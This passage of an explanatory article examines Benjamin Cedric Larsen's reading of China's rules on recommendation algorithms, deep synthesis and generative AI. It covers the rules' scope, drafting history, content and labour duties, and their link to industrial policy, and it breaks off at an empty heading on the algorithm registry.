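# Benjamin Cedric Larsen on China's rules for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

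## Who is Benjamin Cedric Larsen, and which Chinese rules are in question?

Benjamin Cedric Larsen researches the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and trained in Copenhagen and Beijing. His main texts on Chinese regulation date from 2022, when China's first rules specifically for the algorithms behind online services took effect.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of the three sets of rules in question. The recommendation provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, cover algorithms that select, rank or push online content. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The interim measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public. Larsen's analysis deals with the recommendation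 provisions, so applying it to the other two sets of rules means extending it.

### Training and posts

Larsen came to regulation from the study of industry and innovation rather than law. He studied public management in a dual master's program at Copenhagen Business School and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. According to Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, he then worked in China for the Danish Foreign Ministry, NJU Electronics and JD AI, the AI arm of the online retailer JD.com. He returned to the same two schools for his doctorate and spent March 2019 to March 2020 at the Stanford center as a visiting student researcher. According to his biography at New America, a Washington think tank, he researched how AI innovation is organized during those years, with attention to the state's role in governing digital platforms.

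His dissertation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compares the United States and China. It draws on 24 months of field research in the two countries, 4,391 survey observations, 16 interviews and more than 2,000 archival records. Four articles make up its core:

- a study of four kinds of AI regulation in the United States, which finds that regulation may lower managers' intent to adopt AI but makes ethical concerns more salient to them;
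- a study of how AI technologies come to be socially accepted;
- a study of China's National Open Innovation Platforms for AI, the shared platforms that the government assigns to chosen companies;
- a study of whether rivalry with the United States changes how Chinese citizens feel about data privacy, which finds them readier to share data with Chinese companies.

None of the four is about the recommendation provisions. Larsen discusses Chinese AI regulation in the background chapter, as part of the policy landscape. He gives an informed reading of the provisions there, when the rule was new, but the surveys and interviews provide no direct evidence about that reading.

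Larsen signed the acknowledgments in San Francisco in June 2022. An undated Brookings biography, *Benjamin Cedric Larsen*, also places him there, leading projects on AI and machine learning at the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. By October 2024 he was signing articles as the Forum's Initiatives Lead for AI Systems and Safety, and he had the same title on *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* in December 2025. The Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action*, from May 2026, lists him as "Former Initiatives Lead, AI Safety", so he seems to have left between those two dates.

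### His writings on Chinese AI governance

The earliest relevant piece is "Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance", which New America published on 18 November 2019. It is about the companies that the government has chosen to build AI platforms in assigned fields. It came out more than two years before the recommendation provisions took effect, so it covers none of the three rules.

The dissertation followed in mid-2022. By the time Larsen finished it, the recommendation provisions had been in force for about three months.

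Later that year, Brookings published *The geopolitics of AI and the rise of digital sovereignty* (2022) in a series on the economics and regulation of AI. The article compares the European Union, the United States and China, and discusses the recommendation provisions in two paragraphs. It appeared between 14 November 2022, when Larsen consulted a web page cited in a footnote, and 9 December, when a blogger linked to the article.

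That window includes 25 November, the day the CAC and two ministries issued the deep synthesis provisions, but the article does not mention them. Timing only partly explains the omission, since the CAC had released a draft for comment in January 2022, before Larsen finished either text. Larsen could not have discussed the interim measures in 2022 because the CAC published its first draft of them in April 2023.

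His later work for the Forum is about AI in general. In *AI value alignment*, Larsen and Dignum (2024) describe how developers might build human values into AI systems. They say that some countries put individual privacy first while others stress collective security. One of their examples of a "red line", a thing AI must never do, is impersonating humans, which is close to the subject of the deep synthesis provisions, but they do not discuss Chinese regulation.

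### A feed, a face swap and a chatbot

A recommendation algorithm can decide, for example, which clip a short-video app plays next. The app records which clips a user watched to the end and which she skipped. From that record, the algorithm estimates how likely she is to keep watching each of thousands of other clips, and the app plays the one with the highest score. Another person using the same app sees a different feed.

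She then tries a filter that puts her own face on an actor in a famous film scene. The software has learned from many images how faces look from different angles and in different light, and it draws hers into each frame. Under China's rules, this is deep synthesis. The more familiar term "deepfake" refers to deceptive uses of the technology, but the legal term also includes cloned voices, computer-made music and virtual scenes.

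Finally, she asks the app's chatbot for a birthday poem for her father. The chatbot is a generative AI service, which uses a model trained on a very large body of text to generate a new poem.

The legal categories overlap more than the example suggests. The deep synthesis provisions also apply to the poem, because they cover text generation and question-and-answer dialogue. The recommendation provisions are even broader, covering five families of technique: generation and synthesis, personalized pushing, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and scheduling and decision-making. A chatbot inside a video app can therefore come under all three rules.

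Scheduling, the odd item in that list, refers to programs such as those that assign orders to delivery riders and set their time limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counts protection for gig workers among the main features of the recommendation provisions. In his Brookings article, Larsen writes throughout of "recommender engines" and does not mention the riders. He covers most of the rule, the part that deals with what people see on their screens.

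### Issuers, dates and scope

| | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | July 2023 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Issuing bodies | CAC; State Administration for Market Regulation; Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security | CAC; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, of Science and Technology, of Industry and Information Technology, and of Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration |
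| Services covered | Online information services in mainland China that use any of the five families of technique | Online information services in mainland China that use deep synthesis | Services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China |
| Main limits | No general research exemption | No general research exemption | Research and in-house use excluded; separate state rules on news, film, television and literature still apply |

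The market regulator co-issued the recommendation provisions, which reflects their role in protecting consumers. For example, they forbid platforms from using a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. The interim measures have the longest list of issuers, including the state planning commission and the science ministry, which promote industry and research. Their involvement is relevant to the link Larsen draws between regulation and industrial policy.

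The recommendation and deep synthesis provisions have no list of exempt organizations, but they cover only "internet information services", which in Chinese law means supplying information to users over the internet. They are not aimed at a bank's in-house fraud filter. The deep synthesis provisions place duties on both the company that runs the app and "technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying tools. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the CAC coordinates nationally, while the telecommunications and police authorities supervise within their own fields. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the duties as restrictions on false or unwanted content, labels on synthetic material, security assessments, and notice to people whose biometric information is being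 edited.

The interim measures, by contrast, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including a company that lets other firms build a model into their products through a programming interface. They do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. For example, a laboratory can train a model, and a manufacturer can use one to draft internal reports, without coming under the measures.

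The regulators added this exclusion to the final text in July 2023. The April draft had referred to research and development as well as use. The change was a real but limited concession to developers, because a company that wants to earn money from consumers will eventually fall under the rules.

The rules apply to foreign providers even if they stay abroad. If a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

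### Departmental rules, not laws

All three are what Chinese law calls departmental rules, which ministries and agencies write and no legislature votes on. They rank below administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. Administrative regulations rank below laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, and the constitution ranks above them all.

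Larsen calls the recommendation provisions a "law" in his Brookings article. Strictly speaking, they are not one, unlike the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which he discusses in the paragraph before. The shorthand is harmless for a general audience, but it hides this difference.

A departmental rule must be based on higher-ranking legislation. In Sidley's English translation, *Regulations on the Indepth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), the legal bases listed in the opening article of the deep synthesis provisions include the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's measures on internet information services. Agencies have little power to create penalties by departmental rule beyond warnings and modest fines, so the three rules refer to those laws for heavier ones. In suits against government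 bodies, Chinese judges must base their decisions on laws and administrative regulations, but they only consult departmental rules.

The agencies gain speed. The CAC published a draft of the recommendation provisions in August 2021 and the final text about four months later. The interim measures took about three months. The European Union's AI Act, which had to pass through a parliament and a council of governments, took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The Chinese agencies can also revise their rules quickly, which is one reason to give a date for any description of the Chinese framework, including Larsen's.

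### Additions since 2023

The three rules remain the base of the framework, and the authorities have added to them gradually. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The deep synthesis provisions already required labels, and the newer measures define them as a visible or audible mark for the user and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. They also require platforms that distribute content to check for the hidden mark and to warn users when they find it.

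On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The amended law has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is short and sets out policy more than duties for companies, but it is part of a statute, which is a higher level of law than the three rules.

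The CAC then published draft measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, on 27 December 2025. The draft covered products that imitate human personality and communication and engage users emotionally. It dealt with risks such as dependence, which the earlier rules barely address.

China still had no general AI law when the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and companies had to work out their obligations from the separate rules for each kind of service. The State Council had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from the 2025 plan, which referred more loosely to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

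## What does Larsen say the rules are meant to control?

Larsen thinks the recommendation provisions control what people see online and, through that, how they behave. In his reading, users gain some rights against platforms, but platforms must also promote the Communist Party's values and discourage conduct the government dislikes. The text of the provisions supports most of what he writes about content. His claims about behavior are less well supported, partly because he leaves out the articles that would have supported them best.

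### His argument

In his Brookings article, Larsen writes that users can opt out of recommendation algorithms, delete user data, and find out more about where and how platforms use the algorithms. He says companies must promote "positive" information that follows the party's official line, including patriotic and family-friendly material. They must also act against extravagance, over-consumption, antisocial behavior, political activism and excessive interest in celebrities. He concludes that the regulation goes "far beyond the digital space" because it dictates which behavior the central government considers favorable.

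In his footnotes, Larsen cites a full English translation of the provisions, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), from DigiChina, a project at Stanford University. He cites a January 2022 article by A. Huld in China Briefing, a business publication, for the positive content and the list of discouraged behavior. That part of his account summarizes Huld's summary, so it needs checking against the translation.

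### What users can switch off and delete

Article 17 gives users the right to opt out. A platform must offer either a feed that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendations off. If a user turns them off, the platform must stop the recommendations at once.

Larsen is also right about transparency. Article 16 requires platforms to tell users about their recommendation services and to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings "in a suitable manner", which gives companies much discretion over what to disclose. Article 17 also requires them to explain an algorithm's use when it has a major influence on a user's rights and interests.

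Larsen overstates what users can delete. The rules let them delete "user tags", the labels an app attaches to people to personalize their feeds, such as "new parent" or "motorbikes". Deleting a tag does not erase the viewing history from which the app inferred it. To have personal data erased, users must rely on the Personal Information Protection Law.

### From positive content to behavior

Article 6 requires platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Article 11 lists places where such content should appear, including front pages, hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows, and requires a way for staff to intervene manually. Larsen's description is fair, even though no article names the Communist Party or requires family-friendly clips, because Article 1 lists socialist core values among the aims and "positive energy" is a party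 phrase.

His list of discouraged behavior fits the text of the rules less well. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. Article 18 covers some antisocial behavior, but only for minors. It bars platforms from pushing material to them that could lead them to imitate unsafe conduct or violate social morals. No article mentions extravagance, celebrities or political activism.

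Regulators could still use broader wording in the rules to reach those subjects. Article 6 forbids using recommendations to harm national security or upset social order, and Article 9 leaves the handling of "harmful" information to separate rules on online content. The provision closest to a concern with activism requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people to file their algorithms, but it does not order platforms to suppress activism.

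"Dictating" behavior is also too strong a description, because the provisions impose duties on companies. A company may violate them if its app steers a user into spending too much, but the user does not violate them by overspending.

Two articles that Larsen does not discuss in his writing for Brookings are better evidence for his conclusion. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest, and Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences. Both affect life offline, but in ways that many workers and customers would welcome.

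### One user's feed

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a short-video app. She watches motorbike stunts to the end, and lately she has lingered on clips of expensive handbags. The app has to do the following:

1. It tells her that an algorithm recommends clips and publishes an outline of how it works (Article 16).
2. It may tag her "motorbikes" and "handbags", but it may not turn illegal or harmful keywords into tags (Article 10). She can delete either tag (Article 17).
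3. It checks clips against a database of features that identify illegal and harmful material. If it finds an illegal clip, it removes it, keeps a record and reports it to the authorities. If an AI-generated clip has no label, the app adds one before spreading it further (Article 9).
4. It ranks the remaining clips. A stunt may have the highest predicted watch time, but the app may not push it to her if it could lead a minor to copy dangerous riding (Article 18). The app may not tune the ranking to get her hooked either (Articles 8 and 18).
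5. On the opening screen and the list of popular topics, it features content that fits mainstream values, perhaps a clip of volunteers at a flood, even if her tags predict that she will skip it (Article 11).

She then switches personal recommendations off. The app must stop using her profile, but Article 11 has no exception for people who opt out, so the flood volunteers can stay on the opening screen. Her rights do not let her refuse the content that the state wants platforms to promote.

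The company may not use this manual control for its own ends. Article 14 forbids it to manipulate search rankings or popular topics to influence public opinion, although it must still intervene in support of official values.

### The dissertation and the "social control tool"

Larsen gives a drier account in section 2.3.2 of his dissertation, where he says the regulation is meant to increase transparency and give users more control over their data. He adds that it goes beyond individual rights, since operators must follow an ethical code for cultivating "positive energy" and prevent the spread of undesirable or illegal information. He mentions food delivery apps, price discrimination and labor violations, but not celebrities or activism, and he does not conclude that the state is dictating behavior.

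In the dissertation, he describes the provisions as "scheduled to take effect", so he probably wrote the passage before March 2022, at least eight months before the Brookings article came out. Because he cites Huld in both texts, the article's sharper tone is weak evidence that he had learned something new or changed his mind. The two texts also have different subjects, since the dissertation section surveys Chinese policy, while the Brookings article is about rivalry between powers and opens with an American and European warning about "social control at scale".

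Larsen writes that technology is meant to promote social stability under China's latest five-year plan, and that AI should "therefore" be seen as a "social control tool." He adds that this implies a balance between social control and innovation. The phrase appears well after the Brookings article's paragraphs on recommendation algorithms.

Larsen's sourcing is weak. His footnote for the five-year plan instead cites the 2017 national AI development plan, and he cites a 2022 comparison of American and Chinese AI policy by Hine and Floridi for the balance. He also draws his inference too quickly, because a government can seek stability through fair prices as well as through censorship. The remark is best read as a view of Chinese AI policy in general, rather than as his finding about the recommendation provisions. He does not treat control as the only aim.

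### The contrast with the United States

Larsen mainly compares China's rules with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post but leaves the users liable. Larsen thinks this focus on users is partly why American authorities do little to oversee recommendation algorithms. China, by contrast, makes private companies responsible for moderating, banning or promoting certain content.

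The American disputes Larsen describes make the contrast with China clearer. Texas and Florida passed laws to stop platforms from "censoring" users. The platforms replied that moderation and recommendation are expression, which the First Amendment protects from government restraint. The American dispute was over whether a state may stop a company from removing posts, while Chinese regulators require companies to remove some material and promote other material.

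Europe is closer to China on user rights. Larsen says the EU's Digital Services Act gives people better information about why they see certain content and lets them opt out of profiling. The Chinese rule differs in its duty to spread positive energy.

### Face swaps and chatbots

Larsen's published argument covers only the recommendation provisions. The table below compares the duties in those provisions with the duties in the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI rule, to show how far the argument applies to them. For the latter two, it uses China Law Translate's English versions; AGORA archives the deep synthesis translation and reproduces the other in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

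| | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Uphold mainstream values and spread positive energy (Art. 6) | Keep to the correct political direction (Art. 4) | Uphold core socialist values (Art. 4) |
| False content | No fabricated news; news only from sources within the state-approved range (Art. 13) | No fake news; providers must dispel rumors (Arts. 6, 11) | No fake and harmful information; take steps to improve accuracy (Art. 4) |
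| Labels | Add missing labels to synthetic content before spreading it (Art. 9) | Unobtrusive mark on all output; conspicuous label where the public could be misled (Arts. 16, 17) | Label images, video and other output under the deep synthesis provisions (Art. 12) |
| Personal data | Let users delete tags (Art. 17) | Prompt users to get consent from people whose faces or voices they edit (Art. 14) | Consent or another legal basis for personal data in training; handle deletion requests (Arts. 7, 11) |
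| Minors | No content that encourages unsafe imitation; no leading minors into addiction (Art. 18) | No specific duty | Prevent overreliance and addiction (Art. 10) |

Larsen's point about content also applies to the rules on deep synthesis and generative AI. Under the deep synthesis provisions, companies must review both what users enter into a tool and what it produces, so checks begin before publication. The interim measures on generative AI apply even earlier, to the training data. Providers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it and correct the model, for example through further training. Zou and Zhang, who are legal and media scholars, also describe the safety and security of content as a particular concern of the interim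 measures.

The interim measures give accuracy a lower priority than political content. They ban material that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, but require only "effective measures" to increase accuracy. A truthful answer on a forbidden subject would still be a violation. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China center observed in a report by Teng (2023) that the controls loosened during drafting.

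China's rules differ from Section 230 even more for chatbots. The American law protects platforms from liability for content that users post. Article 9 of the interim measures makes a chatbot's provider responsible as a *producer* of online content, even though a user's request prompted the answer.

Larsen's claim about behavior fits the deep synthesis provisions better than the rule he was writing about. The provisions bind users directly by forbidding anyone to make fake news with these tools or remove the labels. Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must act against those who break the rules, for example by warning them or closing their accounts. All of this still concerns online conduct, but regulators moved further into private life on 10 April 2026, when the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on human-like AI services. According to a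 University of Cologne blog post, these measures treat emotional dependence on an AI companion as a risk in its own right.

The protections for individuals also differ from Larsen's account. When someone swaps a face in a video, the provider only has to prompt the user to notify the person shown and get that person's consent. The interim measures do require providers to handle requests to delete personal information, which is close to the right Larsen attributed to the recommendation provisions.

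False content is a concern across all three rules. The 2025 labelling measures apply to providers covered by each rule and aim to stop the spread of false information, according to *China further regulates AI-generated content*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

### Party control and public anger

The drafting history helps explain why the same rule contains both political duties and consumer protections. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, agrees with Larsen that control of information is central. He traces the recommendation provisions to Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not instill values in its readers. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that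 the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

The party had long been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao used software to choose stories based on each reader's interests. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologized. Rules issued in 2019, from which Article 11 derives, divided online content into positive, negative and illegal, and required platforms to use their algorithms accordingly.

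The protections for workers have another origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery algorithms pushed riders to run red lights and ride against traffic. The story spread widely, and in July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. In August the CAC released its draft of the recommendation provisions, which included duties toward workers. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted those duties. Their account is stronger evidence of motive than the wording of the rule alone.

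He also thinks officials added the duties on business practices, including the limits on price discrimination, as the policy developed. The ban on monopolistic uses of algorithms appeared only in the final version, and he thinks the market regulator most likely asked for it. However, not all the changes favored the public. DigiChina notes that the final text dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

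Public concern also influenced the deep synthesis provisions. In February 2019, a video that put one actress's face on another spread across the Chinese internet and started an argument about copyright and people's rights to their own likeness. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee proposed banning the use of technology to infringe those rights. This complaint had little to do with party doctrine, and the provisions' consent requirement addresses it.

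In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu likewise reject the view that Chinese AI governance is monolithic and state-driven. Larsen's Brookings account comes close to that view because it leaves out the journalists, scholars and angry customers who helped shape the rules.

But the authorities can respond to the public while also controlling it. In the years before the *Renwu* article, police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes. Sheehan describes a familiar pattern in which the authorities arrest people who organize without approval while adopting policies to address the cause of public anger. If he is right, Article 20 both protects riders and serves the social stability that Larsen emphasizes.

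## How does he connect regulation with support for Chinese AI companies?

Larsen thinks the Chinese government both restrains and promotes the same technology companies because it needs them for its economic and social plans. He has good evidence of promotion from interviews and policy documents, but his best evidence on how companies react to AI regulation comes from the United States. The 2023 interim measures, which came after his main texts, support his argument better than the recommendation provisions do.

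### Control and favor

In his Brookings article, Larsen writes that companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and SenseTime have become "national champions" or informal members of a "national AI team". He argues that the government pulls them closer to the Communist Party's long-term goals because they are so important. State-run funds buy minority stakes in private companies, and party members then take board seats. The government can also shut down a line of business that conflicts with its priorities, as it did with for-profit tutoring in 2021.

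Larsen's source on government shareholdings is a Reuters report about ByteDance and Weibo, neither of which is on the national AI team. TAL Education is a better example for his argument. The science ministry chose it in August 2019 to build the national platform for AI in education. Two years later, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which was TAL's main business.

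In his dissertation, Larsen also cites the State Council's 2019 guidance on the platform economy. The council told regulators to leave room for new kinds of business, to tailor supervision so that it would not stifle innovation, and to work out oversight together with the leading platforms. Larsen goes straight from this guidance to the recommendation provisions, which makes Chinese policy look steadier than it was. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 legal paper by Angela Huyue Zhang, describes the campaign against big platforms that came in between. In November 2020 the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and regulators of banking, competition, data and education then moved against other platforms. The 2019 guidance did little to protect Chinese technology companies from this campaign, which had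 cut their value by more than $1 trillion by 2022.

### Fifteen national platforms

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and become the main center of AI innovation by 2030. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. SenseTime joined them in September 2018, with computer vision as its field. Ten more companies, including Huawei, JD.com, Xiaomi and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision, joined in August 2019, bringing the total to fifteen.

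Larsen wrote in his 2019 article for New America that the companies get special roles and that the government expects them, in return, to serve as platforms for others. They have to do research, share data and open-source software, help smaller firms and report to the ministry every year.

The third article of the dissertation studies this program. Larsen asks how governments can influence a platform's "boundary resources", meaning the tools and rules through which its owner deals with outside developers. A programming interface that lets a start-up use Baidu's software is one such tool, and the license that limits what the start-up may do with it is one such rule. He conducted 16 interviews at 14 organizations in China in 2018 and 2019, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and JD.com, and compared them with policy documents, company material and press reports. He identifies nine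 mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Cooperation | Brings university researchers together with companies that have data and users |
| Communication | Uses the "national platform" title to signal that it favors open-source AI |
| Contract | Requires yearly progress reports |
| Interoperability | Restricts access to foreign sites and data through the Great Firewall, China's internet filter |
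| Software | Lets some companies pass through the filter with legal private connections |
| Infrastructure | Backs Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Organization | Builds joint systems with companies, such as Alibaba's traffic control in Hangzhou |
| Data | Opens government data to selected partners |
| Procurement | Buys AI services, often giving the supplier access to public data |

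The Great Firewall is a restriction that also supports Chinese companies by keeping out foreign competitors, but it slows their engineers. One told Larsen that a large dataset from an American or European university could take weeks to download. Most large companies have a legal way around the filter, according to the same engineer, while small ones may not. Larsen says nobody knows how much this holds small firms back.

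His main finding is that a government can steer private AI platforms without owning or running them. However, the interviews suggest that the steering was light. The ministry did not specify what the companies had to share, so each decided for itself. They also had commercial reasons to publish their tools, since free software attracts developers. Larsen did not manage to interview any of the officials responsible, and he did not measure whether the program increased innovation. The interviews took place at least two years before the recommendation provisions, so they cannot show how companies weighed the program's benefits against the duties in those rules.

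### An experiment on American managers

Larsen has stronger evidence on regulation itself, but it comes from the United States. For the first article of the dissertation, he and his co-authors surveyed American managers online in August 2019. They collected 2,610 responses and kept 1,245, dropping people who were not managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees or had not paid attention. These managers worked in health care, retail and wholesale, or the car and transport industries.

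The researchers randomly divided the managers into five groups of similar size. All of them read a short text about the spread of AI. For the control group, the text did not mention regulation. The other groups read about one of the following:

- a proposed federal law on algorithms in general;
- the plans of the agency that regulates their own industry;
- existing law, such as liability for negligence;
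- California's data privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, and the average was 3.4. Those who had read about any kind of regulation named about 0.5 fewer than the control group. Reading about the proposed federal law reduced the number by 0.55, or 16% of the average. Reading about the industry's own regulator had the smallest effect, which was not statistically significant.

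Reading about regulation also made managers take ethics more seriously. All four texts led them to give more importance to safety and accidents, while the effects on their views of privacy, bias and transparency varied by text. Managers also said they would give strategy, which included ethical questions, about two percentage points more of their AI budget and spend less on training staff and buying AI products.

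These results do not carry over directly to Chinese companies. The experiment measured what managers intended to do just after reading a paragraph, and none of the texts mentioned political content. It also covered businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and shops, whereas the Chinese rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services. Larsen suggests that regulation could slow businesses that use AI and still spur innovation among those that offer it. Above all, the American managers read only about regulation, while a company like Baidu faces a government that also gives it a national title, buys its services and may listen to it when drafting a rule.

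### One company, two sets of practices

Larsen writes in the Brookings article that the recommendation provisions could speed up "the decoupling of practices" for companies that operate both in China and abroad. In the dissertation he explains that these companies might separate their operations to comply with diverging rules. For example, a video app has to feature officially approved content on its opening screen in China, but would gain nothing from doing so in Denmark.

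This is plausible, but Larsen doesn't name any company that changed its practices because of the rule. ByteDance ran Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere years before the provisions took effect, though the rule gave it another reason to keep the two apps separate.

Larsen sees such separation as part of a wider move toward digital sovereignty, a nation's ability to control its digital future, including its data, hardware and software. He describes a loop in which governments that fear losing access to vital technology build their own, and the resulting separation increases that fear. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, Google stopped supplying the company with its Android system, and Huawei put more effort into its own system, HarmonyOS. In May 2022 China told central government agencies and state-backed companies to replace foreign computers within two years.

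The recommendation provisions fit this account only loosely, because they do not deal with chips, operating systems or foreign suppliers. They increase the state's control over what people in China see. This is sovereignty in a broad sense, but officials would have wanted that control even if no foreign supplier had ever cut China off. By using sovereignty to mean both control over content and independence from foreign suppliers, Larsen makes a censorship rule look more like a response to American sanctions than it was.

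In the conclusion of his dissertation, however, he suggests that countries could agree on some technical practices, such as how to govern recommendation systems. Both predictions could come true, because an opt-out button can work in much the same way in Shanghai and Paris even though a duty to promote party values cannot. China has also loosened some barriers since he wrote. Zhang reports that, after businesses complained, the CAC proposed in September 2023 to drop security assessments for most transfers of data abroad.

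### How the interim measures changed

The CAC published its draft of the interim measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and Zhang compare it with the final text of July. The main changes were these:

| | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as use | No coverage of research or in-house use without a public service |
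| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove the output, correct the model and report; no deadline |
| User profiles | No profiling based on what users type | No such ban |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service | Warnings and limits on functions also possible |
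| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | No fines of its own; suspension possible |
| Support for industry | One article of general support | Three articles on innovation, applications, chips, data and computing power |

The change to the training data rule mattered most in practice. Developers train large models on text from across the internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it is true, so every provider would have broken the draft rule from its first day. The final version instead requires companies to make an effort, which they can demonstrate.

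Not every change helped companies. Sun and Zeng read the final text as requiring companies to give inspectors their actual training data and algorithms, while the draft required only descriptions. Companies can also still be fined under other laws.

Sun and Zeng think comments from industry and legal experts contributed to the changes. They list Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk among the participants. The first five are also on the science ministry's list of fifteen national platforms, and that ministry co-issued the final text. This is close to the State Council's 2019 recommendation that regulators work with leading platforms. The companies' involvement is also better evidence for Larsen's argument than anything he had in 2022, because companies the state promotes appear to have helped soften a rule that restrains them.

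The new articles add industrial policy to the rule. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Article 6 encourages Chinese innovation in algorithms, software frameworks and chips, as well as shared training data and the use of "safe and reliable" chips. This is what Larsen means by digital sovereignty, and it is far more explicit here than in the recommendation provisions. However, the articles commit no money, and a company could hardly enforce them.

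### Do the rules help or slow Chinese AI?

Larsen describes a government that balances control against innovation. Zhang goes further, arguing that Chinese AI rules themselves help the industry grow. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that a law can change behavior through the message it conveys as well as the threat of penalties. People can learn from a law what the government wants, and they can use it as a common point around which to coordinate.

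Zhang argues that the interim measures signaled support to investors and encouraged cooperation on AI. Investors were nervous after the crackdown on technology companies, and the economy was weak in 2023. When the CAC's strict draft came back in a milder form with six more agencies behind it, investors could infer that officials who favored growth had prevailed. The final text also told ministries, local governments and companies to work together on data and computing power. Zhang adds that the state has little reason to regulate AI harshly because it is a policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in the industry. She concludes that the measures do little to protect the public and may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents later.

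Comparing the two texts supports Zhang's view of the direction of change. Her reading is not fully independent of Sun and Zeng's, though, since Jingxian Zeng worked as her research assistant. The effect on investors is harder to establish, because a milder final text could reassure them and still leave companies with more duties than they would have without any rule. Zhang also concedes that a measure labelled "interim" is a weak promise.

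Critics of the rules argue that these duties could hold Chinese AI back. Zhang cites two examples of this view from 2023, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Helen Toner and colleagues and reporting in the *Washington Post*. A company has to filter training data, test for forbidden answers and, if its service can shape public opinion, pass a security assessment before launch. This takes money and time, and a start-up has less of both than Alibaba. Zhang describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had at the time. But the authorities also kept some foreign competitors out. In early 2023, they told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

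At least one Chinese model released since then counts against the stronger predictions of harm. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and coding tests.

This does not prove Zhang right, because model quality is a poor measure of the harm done by the interim measures. The measures exempt research, so most of their duties begin only when a company offers a model to the public. Delayed launches, or start-ups that gave up, would be better evidence of harm. As Zhang notes, American export restrictions hinder Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. Where Chinese developers are behind, a shortage of chips could explain much of the gap even if regulation had no effect.

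DeepSeek's success also raises a doubt about the promotion that Larsen describes. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so it was not among the fifteen companies that the science ministry had chosen by 2019. Alibaba was among them and also makes leading models, but the ministry had chosen it for smart cities.

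## How does the algorithm registry work, and are the rules enforced?

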